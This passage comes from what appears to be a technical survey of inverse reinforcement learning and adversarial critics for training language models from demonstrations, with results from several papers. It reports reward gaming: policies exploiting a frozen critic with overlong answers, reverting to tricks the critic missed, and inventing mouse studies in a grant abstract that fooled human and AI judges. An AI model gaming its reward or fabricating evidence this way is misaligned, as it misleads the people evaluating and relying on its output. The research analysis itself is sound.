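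Maximum entropy treats frequency as a sign of quality, so B's reward goes up even if the experts write B out of habit. To avoid this, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) return to Ng and Russell's approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. The developer sets a limit on how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible reward, and the method keeps every reward consistent with those limits. If the limit for the experts in the table is 0.1, the method rules out a reward of 1 for A and 0 for the others, because the experts would fall 0.4 short. Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of rewards that remain. Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy estimates can stay wrong by a fixed amount in cases where their own method gets arbitrarily close.

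Their approach also has drawbacks. Someone has to quantify how far short each writer falls, and the method needs extra rules to exclude a constant reward, which still meets every limit.

### The inner loop

The maximum-entropy gradient depends on the policy's average features, and the policy changes whenever the reward does. Each update to the weights therefore requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem to find the best policy for the new reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also solves one such problem per round. If training a language model against a fixed reward took a day, their 30 rounds would take a month.

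Ziebart and colleagues could compute Z because many routes pass through the same junction. Their algorithm works backwards from the destination, computes the total over routes from each junction once, and reuses it for every route through that junction. Totals can't be reused this way for text, because the state is the whole text so far and two different openings never lead to the same state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, too many to compute Z by going through them all.

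A developer can estimate the averages by drawing a few thousand answers and taking the mean of their features. But the answers have to come from a policy that fits the current reward, and finding that policy takes most of the computation.

### GAIL

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned the need to learn a reward first when the goal is a policy. They proved that learning a reward by maximum-entropy IRL and then optimising it gives the same policy as a single optimisation that brings the policy's occupancy measure close to the expert's. The occupancy measure records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The restriction placed on the reward determines what counts as "close". With no restriction, the match has to be exact, which is useless with a finite set of demonstrations because the policy could never write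 a letter that nobody had demonstrated.

Their method, GAIL, measures closeness with a critic. The critic sees actions from the expert and from the policy, and outputs D, the probability that an action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, which only swaps D and 1 − D in the formulas.) The policy π and the critic pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

minimise over π, maximise over D: E_expert[log D] + E_policy[log(1 − D)] − λH(π),

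where E is an average, H is the policy's entropy and λ sets how much entropy counts.

The best possible critic has a simple formula. Suppose the expert gives an answer with probability e and the policy gives it with probability p. That answer contributes e log D + p log(1 − D) to the critic's objective. Setting the derivative, e/D − p/(1 − D), to zero gives

D = e ÷ (e + p), or expert ÷ (expert + policy).

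When the policy picks answers at random, the optimal critic scores A at 0.64, B at 0.47 and C at 0.23. An answer scores above 0.5 if the experts write it more often than the policy does, and below 0.5 if they write it less often.

Substituting this critic into the objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between policy and expert, apart from a constant and the entropy term. The divergence is KL(policy ‖ m) + KL(expert ‖ m), where m is the average of the two distributions. It is zero only when the policy matches the expert.

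GAIL avoids the inner loop of solving the reinforcement learning problem for each critic. It samples from the policy, takes one gradient step on the critic and one limited step on the policy with −log(1 − D) as the reward, and repeats. The critic can be a neural network, so nobody has to list the features.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, and it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, teaching a simulated humanoid to walk, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behaviour cloning never got past 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target with an arm. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward. This matters less for text, which needs no simulator.

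### AIRL

GAIL's critic is of little use once training ends. When the policy matches the expert, the critic's output D is 0.5 for every answer, so every answer earns the same reward. Ng and Russell had to exclude this kind of constant reward.

Saving a critic from earlier in training doesn't solve the problem, because its scores depend on the policy it was trained against. Suppose a policy overuses A, writing it 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. The optimal critic gives A 0.40, B 0.86 and C 0.67. Those scores are right for correcting that policy, but a new model trained on them would learn to avoid A, the answer the experts like best.

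Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the form of the critic so that it contains a reward that doesn't depend on the policy. Their method, AIRL, uses

D = exp(f) ÷ (exp(f) + π),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and f is a learned function. The algorithm fills in π, which a language model can compute exactly for its own text, and trains only f. The critic's objective is the same as in GAIL:

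maximise over f: E_expert[log D] + E_policy[log(1 − D)].

The optimal critic is still expert ÷ (expert + policy), and D can equal that only if exp(f) equals the expert's probability. So f converges to the logarithm of how often the experts give each answer, whatever the policy does. In the example, f is −0.51 for A, −1.20 for B and −2.30 for C. A's value is higher than B's by ln 2 and higher than C's by ln 6. These are the same differences as under maximum-entropy IRL, but AIRL finds them without the inner loop.

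The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, so its objective is

maximise over π: E_policy[f − log π].

The second term rewards variety. Without it, the policy would learn to write A every time. When the critic is optimal, this reward equals log(expert ÷ policy), and its average over the policy's answers is −KL(policy ‖ expert). AIRL's policy therefore minimises KL(policy ‖ expert). Maximum-entropy IRL instead maximises the probability of the demonstrations, which minimises KL(expert ‖ policy).

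The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters when a policy can't match the expert exactly. A policy that always writes A has a KL(policy ‖ expert) of only 0.51, because the experts often write A too. Its KL(expert ‖ policy) is infinite, because it never writes B or C. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.33, out of a maximum of 1.39. AIRL and GAIL therefore penalize a policy only mildly for doing one thing the experts do and leaving out the rest, while maximum likelihood rules such a policy out.

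Finn and colleagues proposed the same form of critic in 2016, but theirs judged whole sequences of actions, whereas AIRL judges one action at a time. When Fu and colleagues tested the earlier version, it failed on all but the simplest of four tasks because the critic overfitted and gave the policy little to learn from. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, it scored −671, while AIRL scored 1,840.

### Rewards that outlast the policy

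Judging single actions creates a new problem in tasks with many steps, because f becomes the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action, which mixes what the expert wants with how the environment works. In a maze, such a reward favours turning left where the expert did, even after someone moves the wall so that the way round is on the right.

Fu and colleagues split f into two parts,

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

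where s is the current state and s′ is the next one. The function g depends only on the state and is meant to hold the reward itself, while h estimates how promising a state is. If the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected, g recovers the true reward up to a constant.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant". After learning a reward from demonstrations of a healthy ant running, they disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130. GAIL's policy, transferred directly to the disabled ant, scored −59 and didn't move it forward. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the learned reward was useful but well short of the true one. Restricting the reward to states also lowered performance when the body and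 environment stayed the same, cutting AIRL's score on Half-Cheetah from 1,840 to 892.

| Method | What it brings closer to the expert | Reusable reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell | Nothing directly; it picks the reward with the widest margin | Yes, but a heuristic chooses it |
| Abbeel and Ng | Average features | No, only policies |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | KL(expert ‖ policy) | Yes, within the chosen features |
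| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon divergence | No, only a policy |
| AIRL | KL(policy ‖ expert) | Yes, most reliably if it depends only on the state |

Sun and van der Schaar draw the same line between the two adversarial methods, listing GAIL under imitation and AIRL under inverse reinforcement learning.

The ant experiment provides little evidence about how well a reward for text would transfer. Appending a token always has the same effect, so the environment never changes the way the ant's body did. A developer would want to reuse the reward on new prompts or to train a different model, and Fu and colleagues tested neither. Their proof that the reward can be recovered doesn't extend to text either. It requires that any two states be linked by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can follow from some common state. A text has only one possible predecessor, the same text without its last token,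 so texts with different openings are never linked.

With unlimited demonstrations and a critic that can represent anything, AIRL's f is the logarithm of the expert's probability, which SFT estimates directly. The case for adding a learned reward to SFT when the set of letters is limited therefore depends on training the policy on its own drafts, and on the critic learning something general about good letters that it can apply to letters no expert wrote.

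## Training language models with a critic that learns from expert answers

Since 2024, several groups have trained language models using critics that learn from expert answers. A critic only has to tell whether an expert or the model wrote an answer, and it can often do that from length, layout or characteristic phrases. Its score is useful as a reward only if the score depends on more than these cues.

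### A classifier in place of human comparisons

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) proposed using demonstrations instead of the usual comparisons to make a chatbot more helpful and less harmful. They call this alignment from demonstrations, and SFT is its simplest form. Like maximum-entropy IRL, SFT minimises the forward KL, KL(expert ‖ policy), so a small policy may spread its probability over kinds of answer it can't write well. AIRL minimises the reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ expert), which lets the policy concentrate on the kinds it can write well.

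Computing the reverse KL requires knowing how likely the expert would be to give each answer the policy wrote, and nobody knows this. Sun and van der Schaar therefore use AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), where D is a classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer came from the expert. An answer with a D of 90% gets a reward of 2.2, and one with a D of 50% gets 0.

AIRL alternates between updating the critic and the policy, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, so Sun and van der Schaar trained their classifier only once. GPT-4 had written the demonstrations and the policies were much smaller models, so a classifier could have told their answers apart by format or choice of verbs. To prevent this, they first fine-tuned the policy on the demonstrations, then trained the classifier to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers, rather than the demonstrations themselves,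 from the original model's. The two models write in mostly the same way, so the classifier has to rely on what the demonstrations changed. Those changes still include any of GPT-4's mannerisms that the policy picked up, so this only reduces the problem.

They tested the method on prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, with about 42,700 demonstrations of helpfulness and 25,600 of harmlessness. Supervised fine-tuning was enough for harmlessness, where good answers vary little, but fell short of the demonstrations on helpfulness. They had the fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the classifier scored highest. GPT-4 judged the selected answers better than the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones 93% of the time on helpfulness and worse 3% of the time. On harmlessness, it judged them better 68% of the time and worse 18% of the time.

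Sun and van der Schaar also compared the classifier with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Answers selected by the classifier beat those selected by the reward model 42% to 23% on harmlessness and lost 32% to 38% on helpfulness, with the rest tied. Demonstrations therefore worked about as well as comparisons, but GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, and it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The classifier only chose among finished answers. Training a policy against it would have been a harder test, because the policy could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

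### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. If the larger model is a commercial product, they usually see its text but not its probabilities, and the standard method is SFT on that text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues, 2025) added a critic that trains alongside the policy.

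Their critic starts as a copy of the policy, with an extra layer that outputs a single score for a whole answer. For each prompt, it scores one answer from the stronger model, GPT-5-Chat, and one from the policy. It learns by minimising

−log σ(score of GPT-5-Chat's answer − score of the policy's answer),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If both answers score the same, the loss is 0.69, and if GPT-5-Chat's answer is one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. GRPO then trains the policy to raise its own scores, the critic updates on the new answers, and the cycle repeats.

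On held-out chat prompts, a 14-billion-parameter policy scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 with the critic, while GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. On instructions from another source, SFT lowered the policy's score from 49.1 to 48.2, and the critic raised it to 50.4. GPT-4o assigned these scores, and the differences are small. Human annotators also preferred the critic-trained models, which won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost every comparison. The SFT model's answers shared more short phrases with GPT-5-Chat's but scored lower, which suggests that the critic rewarded more than matching phrases.

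Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when Ye and colleagues kept updating the critic. When they instead trained a critic on a fixed policy's answers and then froze it, the new policy began exploiting it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The critic also needed an initial round of training. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 49.0, about the same as the 49.2 it got from SFT alone. With it, the policy scored 50.8.

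A critic that keeps updating can also overreact to the latest version of the policy. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that the ideal critic's score has the same form as AIRL's reward, log(stronger model's probability ÷ policy's probability), plus a constant for each prompt. In their example, there are two kinds of answer, A and B. The stronger model writes A 80% of the time and the current policy writes it 20% of the time, so the ideal critic scores A above B by

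log(0.8 ÷ 0.2) − log(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 2.77.

But if recent versions of the policy wrote A half the time, the drop to 20% may be temporary. If half of the policy answers shown to the critic come from those versions, A makes up 35% of them and the gap shrinks to 2.01, so the critic still gives A the higher score but pushes the policy toward it less strongly.

Replaying old answers this way raised results on chat benchmarks by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, averaged across test sets. During training, the critic's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once with replay and six times without it.

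### Comparing two answers side by side

Expert answers rarely include the reasoning behind them. A model that reasons before answering could reach the same answer through a huge number of reasoning traces, and the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them. SFT on the answers alone trains the model to skip the reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead learns a reward for answers and leaves the policy to develop its own reasoning.

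Their derivation starts from the policy that maximises a reward with a KL penalty, which gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting model's probability × exp(reward ÷ β).

Maximizing the likelihood of the expert's answers under this policy gives the maximum-entropy gradient again, with a neural network in place of feature weights.

In the simplest version, a critic reads one answer and labels it as the expert's or the policy's. As the policy improves, the critic has to guess, and the policy's reward becomes a coin flip. The method that Cai and colleagues settled on, RARO, shows the critic both answers:

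1. The policy reasons about a question and writes 16 answers.
2. The critic compares each one with the expert's answer, reasons about the pair, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, about 0.55 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
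5. GRPO updates both on the results.

The size of the tie reward determines when the critic should pick an answer instead of declaring a tie. If the critic picks correctly with probability p, its average reward for picking is p, so declaring a tie is better whenever p is below 0.55. Once the answers are indistinguishable, p is 0.5 and the critic should always declare a tie. The policy then receives a steady 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 at random. In practice, the critic settled at declaring a tie about 70% of the time.

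The policy and the critic are the same model with different instructions, which saves memory. Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than an RLVR step, and RARO also needed more steps. Half of the critic's pairs come from earlier in training. Without them, the policy could return to an old trick that the critic no longer detected.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. The first was Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. The second was solving problems from DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The third was writing poetry. They took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each, then used the original poem as the expert answer. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem or the original was better.

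| Method | Countdown accuracy (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath accuracy (7 billion) | Poems judged better than the expert's (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Likelihood of the expert's answer as reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RLVR | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On Countdown, RARO came close to RLVR's accuracy without a verifier. The policy learned to try combinations, check whether the results were too high or too low, and try again, although the expert answers contained no examples of this. Its accuracy rose from 33% with 256 tokens of reasoning to 61% with 4,096, while SFT stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit. On DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, RARO achieved a little over half of RLVR's improvement.

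The poetry result is harder to interpret. GPT-5 rated a quarter of the policy's poems above published ones, but no human readers judged them. Rewards also fluctuated during training on poems, but not on the other two tasks.

The critic seems to have learned less about poems than about mathematics. In a further experiment, Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each prompt and used the critic to run a knockout tournament among them. Accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.5% to 68.4%, so the critic could often pick out a correct answer. The win rate for poems stayed at 25.0%, and their average score rose only from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. The critic may have learned enough to move the policy towards published poetry without being able to choose between two of the policy's better poems.

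To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed one at a time and retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% | |
| No tie option | 38.6% | |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% | The policy's reward became much noisier |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9% | The critic always declared a tie |
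| No old answers | 35.4% | Rewards swung widely after about 300 steps, then training collapsed |

SFT scored 35.7%, so removing any one of the last three features eliminated most or all of the method's advantage over it. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the two smaller drops could be due to chance.

### Rewarding the likelihood of the expert's answer

A simpler reward needs no critic. The policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability that it would then give to the expert's answer,

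log π(expert's answer | question, reasoning).

Reasoning that makes the expert's answer more likely scores higher. Cai and colleagues tried two versions of this score and reported the better one for each task. One multiplied the log-probability of the expert's answer by 0.1 and cut off the result at −1. The other was ten times the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the expert's answer.

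On DeepMath, this method was the best of the alternatives that didn't use a verifier, but on Countdown it barely improved on the untrained model. Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model reasoned too poorly for the probabilities to be a useful training signal. Another likely reason is that many Countdown problems have several solutions, and reasoning that leads to a different correct solution can make the expert's solution less likely.

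Poems make this problem much worse, because a good plan could lead to countless poems besides the expert's. The formulas also suggest that the reward could fail to distinguish between reasoning traces. If a poem has 100 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, its log-probability is −69. Multiplying by 0.1 gives −6.9, which the first version cuts off at −1. Every reasoning trace would then get a reward of −1, leaving no differences for GRPO to learn from. The second version avoids the cutoff, but the policy predicts each token from both the reasoning and the expert's preceding lines, and the lines probably help more. On poems, the better version raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score only from 54.0 to 55.4, compared with 65.4 for SFT.

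This reward therefore suits short answers that allow little variation, for which a developer could often use a verifier or a reference answer anyway.

### Scoring the steps of an argument

Some demonstrations include the expert's reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses such demonstrations to train a critic that can score every token of a reasoning trace. Scoring each step could give the policy feedback on where an argument went wrong, which a single score for the answer does not.

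R-AIRL trains the critic to distinguish good traces from bad ones, rather than simply to identify who wrote them. The good examples are the expert's traces and any policy trace that reaches the expert's final answer. The bad examples are the policy's other traces and copies of the expert's traces with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus. Both groups therefore contain text in the expert's style and in the policy's, so style is a poor guide to which group a trace belongs to.

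Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on school mathematics, medical questions and a broad multiple-choice exam. The most stable version scored only the end of each trace. It beat SFT on the expert's reasoning in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, by 14 to 16 points in mathematics and by less than two points elsewhere. Scoring every token was riskier. In mathematics, one model reached 85.8% with a single score per trace, 70.1% with SFT and 38.4% with a score for every token. Fanconi and colleagues think this is because scoring every token multiplies the critic's mistakes.

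The detailed scores were better at locating errors. The researchers inserted one mistake into a correct mathematical argument and looked for the sharpest drop in the critic's score. With the best of the three models, the drop came within one token of the mistake 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The critic had seen the same kinds of mistakes in training, so it might be less accurate on errors that a model makes naturally.

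R-AIRL needs no separate verifier, but it checks whether two final answers match, which serves much the same purpose. When the researchers removed this check, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 56% to 31%. The correlation between the critic's reward and correctness was 0.47 with the check and 0.18 without it. Open-ended writing, such as a condolence letter, has no final answer to compare, so the part of the method that mattered most has no obvious equivalent there.

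### Hiding the verifier

If GPT-5 gives a high score to a poem by a critic-trained policy, it's hard to tell whether the critic learned about poetry or about some other feature that GPT-5 scores highly. Arithmetic problems have correct answers, so researchers can withhold the verifier during training and use it afterwards to measure what the policy learned. An answer that is only a number also contains almost no stylistic cues for the critic to use.

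In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on a method they call RAL. The critic is a separate model, so it can be much larger than the policy. It reads one final answer at a time, without the reasoning, and outputs the probability that the answer came from the reference set. That probability is the policy's only reward, whereas *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a critic with a verifier.

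Bou and colleagues used the critic's probability D as the reward instead of AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) because training was more stable. When D rises from 0.98 to 0.99, their reward rises by only 0.01, but AIRL's rises by 0.7. A slightly overconfident critic can therefore distort AIRL's reward much more.

They stabilised training in three other ways, using the second and third only in their final experiment:

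- **An update gate.** The critic skips its update when its recent accuracy is above a threshold, usually 75%. A critic that recognises every policy answer would score them all near zero and give the policy little to learn from. After at most 20 or 50 skips, depending on the task, it updates anyway.
- **Replay.** A third of the critic's training examples involve answers from earlier in training.
- **Averaged weights.** A second copy of the critic gives the rewards. At each update it moves 0.5% of the way towards the copy in training, so the reward changes gradually.

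The tests covered three tasks. In the first, the policy multiplied two four-digit numbers. The second was a version of Countdown in which it wrote the solution into a small program. In the third, it worked out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as lines of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO in SMILES and has the formula C2H6O.

| Training | Multiplication accuracy | Countdown reward, out of 100 | Chemical formula accuracy |
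|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5% | 44.9 | 94.5% |
| RLVR | 93.8% | 85.8 | 67.9% |
| RAL, critic the same size as the policy | 86.1% | 71.8 | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger critic | 94.9% | 87.8 | 81.6% |

With a large enough critic, RAL matched RLVR to within the margin of error on multiplication and Countdown. The critic for multiplication had 4 billion parameters and the policy had 0.6 billion, while the one for Countdown had 32 billion and the policy had 1.7 billion. On Countdown, smaller critics stopped helping or made the policy worse. RAL also trained for longer than RLVR, and a larger critic increases the compute needed for every training step, although the developer can discard it after training.

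SFT did badly on multiplication because it trained the model to state the product immediately, and a model of that size can't multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. On chemical formulae, SFT beat every other method by a wide margin, perhaps because converting SMILES to a formula takes little explicit reasoning and can be learned by direct imitation. SFT is worth trying first because it takes far less compute than training with a critic.

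RAL beat RLVR on chemical formulae, perhaps because the critic could rank wrong answers by how wrong they were. When all eight of the policy's answers to a prompt are wrong, a verifier gives them the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from them. The critic may still score an answer with one extra hydrogen atom above one that is far off. In Bou and colleagues' runs, higher scores did correlate with smaller errors, more strongly for larger critics. On multiplication, the correlation persisted even when the critic could barely distinguish the policy's answers from the reference answers.

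These results don't quite show that a critic can learn a task from reference answers alone. The critic's instructions for multiplication said that a reference is the exact product, and those for Countdown listed the rules for a valid solution. A language model that can do some arithmetic could use those hints to check answers, and nobody could write equally precise hints for a condolence letter. Chemistry is the cleanest test because the critic received only the question and had to judge whether the answer was a reference. RAL passed this test in the sense that its accuracy rose well above RLVR's, though it stayed below SFT's.

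### Grant abstracts that pass for real ones

Bou and colleagues then tested scientific writing, a task with no verifier. They first asked a policy to write a plausible research abstract without naming a field, while the critic learned from 5,000 biomedical abstracts. The policy learned to write almost entirely about biomedicine while still covering varied topics, so the critic had passed on a preference that appeared in neither model's instructions. A judge with fixed weights failed to pass on this preference, even though its instructions named the field.

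The harder test used abstracts of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The policy had 32 billion parameters and generated each abstract from only the grant's title. The critic had 235 billion parameters and learned from about 20,000 real abstracts. Evaluators saw a title with one real and one generated abstract and had to say which was generated. The human evaluators all had, or were working towards, a PhD in a biomedical field.

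| Who wrote the generated abstract | How often human experts mistook it for the real one |
|---|---|
| RAL | 55% |
| The same model before training | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% |

The experts were wrong about RAL's abstracts 55% of the time, and guessing would have made them wrong 50% of the time, so they couldn't tell these abstracts from real ones. It is less clear how much of this came from the training, because the 55% has a margin of error of nine points and the rate for the untrained model was 44%, so the gap could be chance. Tests with five language models as evaluators give stronger evidence that the training had an effect. RAL's abstracts fooled them 35% of the time on average, while those from the untrained model, SFT and the commercial models fooled them at most 4% of the time.

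The test measures how closely an abstract resembles a real one, so an abstract with little scientific worth can still do well. Given only a title about a nanomedicine for acute kidney injury, the trained policy wrote an abstract reporting preliminary studies in which the treatment had worked better in mice than the leading drug in development. The policy had no studies to report, but the abstract fooled all five language models and most of the human experts who judged it.

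Real applicants often cite preliminary results, so citing some makes an abstract look more realistic, and the critic could not check whether the studies had taken place. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the critic. The critic could then compare an abstract's claims with the evidence, but it would still learn what funded abstracts look like, not whether the research deserved the money.

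## How rewards learned from demonstrations go wrong

Rewards learned from demonstrations can fail in several ways. A critic can reward a policy for making up mouse studies. Different rewards may explain the same demonstrations, or the experts may not choose the way the learner assumes. The critic may score superficial cues, and training it against the policy may never converge. Even without these problems, the policy may copy the experts' mistakes.

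### Many rewards for one behaviour

An expert's behaviour never picks out a single reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every letter leaves the best letter the best, and so does doubling every reward. Tasks with several steps allow a less obvious change, called potential shaping. Choose any number Φ for each state, and replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

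Over a whole task, these additions cancel, because the policy loses on leaving a state what it gained by reaching it. If Φ is zero at the end, the total changes only by −Φ(starting state), which is the same for every policy. With no discounting, for example, a reward could add ten points for a letter's opening line and subtract them at the last line without changing how it ranks complete letters.

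*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows when this ambiguity matters. If the expert follows the Boltzmann rule and the learner knows exactly how often she makes each choice, every reward that fits ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so any of them will do as long as the environment stays the same. If the learner instead assumes that the expert acts optimally, as Ng and Russell did, the rewards that fit have the same best policies but can rank the others differently. Training depends on those other rankings early on, when the policy writes mostly mediocre letters.

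The choice among rewards starts to matter when a developer reuses one in a new setting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why with a three-state example, adapted here to a letter. A writer can send her first draft now for a reward of 0.5, or revise it for no immediate reward and send it one step later for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, revising is worth 0.9, so she revises.

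Suppose we now add 9 to the reward for starting to revise and subtract 10 from the reward for sending the revised letter, lowering it to −9. Revising is still worth 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, so the writer behaves the same way. But if someone reuses the altered reward with a discount factor of 0.95, revising is worth 9 − 0.95 × 9 = 0.45, and sending the first draft looks better. Under the original reward, revising would have been worth 0.95. However close the two discount factors are, a large enough shaping term can reverse the order. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the transition rule, showing that no standard model of an expert guarantees that a reward will carry over to an environment with different transitions, even if the difference affects only one state.

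Fu and colleagues addressed this by letting the reward depend only on the state. They recovered the true reward exactly in small random environments with 16 states and four actions. For text, this restriction rules out nothing, because the state is the whole text so far, including the token the policy has just chosen. A reward that depends only on the state can therefore still contain any shaping term.

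Text is easier in other respects. If the reward scores a complete answer as a single step, there is no discounting and there are no intermediate states for reward shaping. Under the Boltzmann rule with a known β, only a constant for each prompt remains unknown, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. The constant could still cause problems if a developer used the reward to compare letters written for different prompts, for instance when choosing which to keep as training data.

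Answers to new prompts are harder to score correctly. Two critics may give the same score to every letter to a bereaved colleague, even though one has learned to score warmth and the other formality. They would give different scores to a letter to a bereaved child, and we can't tell from the original demonstrations which score is right.

One way to narrow the choice is to focus on the cases that the current reward handles worst. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the reward behind language models that they had trained to write less toxic text. They paired each trained model's answers with the original model's and treated the trained model's answer as the better one. The recovered reward was a weighted sum of the numbers that a pretrained model uses to represent a text. When the current reward ranked a pair wrongly or gave both answers almost the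 same score, their method required a wider gap between the two scores. Training on the recovered reward reduced toxicity more than training on rewards from standard methods, and nearly as much as training on the true reward.

Patel and colleagues also prove that requiring wider gaps shrinks the set of rewards that fit. Unless something limits the size of the weights, though, this requirement excludes only rewards that score a pair exactly equal, because multiplying all the weights by a large number widens every gap without changing any ranking. And if two letters are equally good, requiring a gap between them makes the reward less accurate.

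### A wrong model of the expert

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner needs a model of how the expert chooses, such as the Boltzmann rule, but nobody chooses exactly as these models assume. Skalse and Abate asked how far the expert can depart from the model before the inferred reward goes badly wrong. They measured the error as a distance between rewards, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

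For the Boltzmann rule and for maximum entropy, they found that the inferred reward is certain to be within a distance ε of the true one if and only if the expert always behaves as the model would predict for some reward within ε of the truth. Her errors must therefore resemble the effects of a slightly different preference. A writer whose haste makes her letters a little too short meets this condition, because she behaves like someone who likes brevity slightly more than she does. But a writer who uses the same stock phrase in every letter out of habit fails it, because she behaves like someone who loves the phrase.

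Some wrong assumptions are harmless. If an expert writes A twice as often as B, a learner that assumes a β of 1 infers that A is worth 0.69 more, and one that assumes a β of 2 infers 0.35 more, but both rank A above B. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did real damage, but their learner saw only a few choices, while the learner in this example is assumed to know the expert's whole policy.

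Other assumptions have to be exactly right. If the expert's discount factor is 0.91 and the learner assumes 0.9, the error can be about 0.5, no better than picking an unrelated reward. Any mistake about the transition rule can cause an error just as large. Scoring complete answers as single steps avoids both problems. The assumption that the expert is optimal is the least robust, since Skalse and Abate prove that it allows no departure at all.

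Small errors in the observed behaviour can also do great damage, including when the behaviour is writing text. Suppose letter B is worth 0.01 more than letter C to the expert. With a β of 1, she picks B 50.25% of the time. If the values were swapped, she would pick B 49.75% of the time. Distinguishing 50.25% from an even split with reasonable confidence would take about 160,000 choices. With fewer, the learner could easily infer the wrong order. Writing C instead of B would lose only 0.01 in value, but if the policy were writing only B and C, GRPO would move it toward the wrong letter as fast as if the difference were large.

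Requiring the reward to have a minimum size doesn't help. A large constant can supply the size while the differences between letters remain tiny.

These are all worst-case results, so a single awkward reward is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors but a more accurate model reduced them. Skalse and Abate also suggest that the guarantees might improve if the true reward is simple and the learner considers only simple rewards.

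Simplicity is not enough, however, when the learner also has to work out what kinds of mistake the expert makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, biases included. Suppose a writer's condolence letters are kind but full of clichés. A sensible explanation is that she wants to comfort people and falls back on clichés when she can't find the words. But three other explanations fit her letters exactly:

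- She wants nothing, and her planner would produce these letters whatever she wanted.
- She wants precisely these words, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants anything but these words, and she always does the opposite of what she wants.

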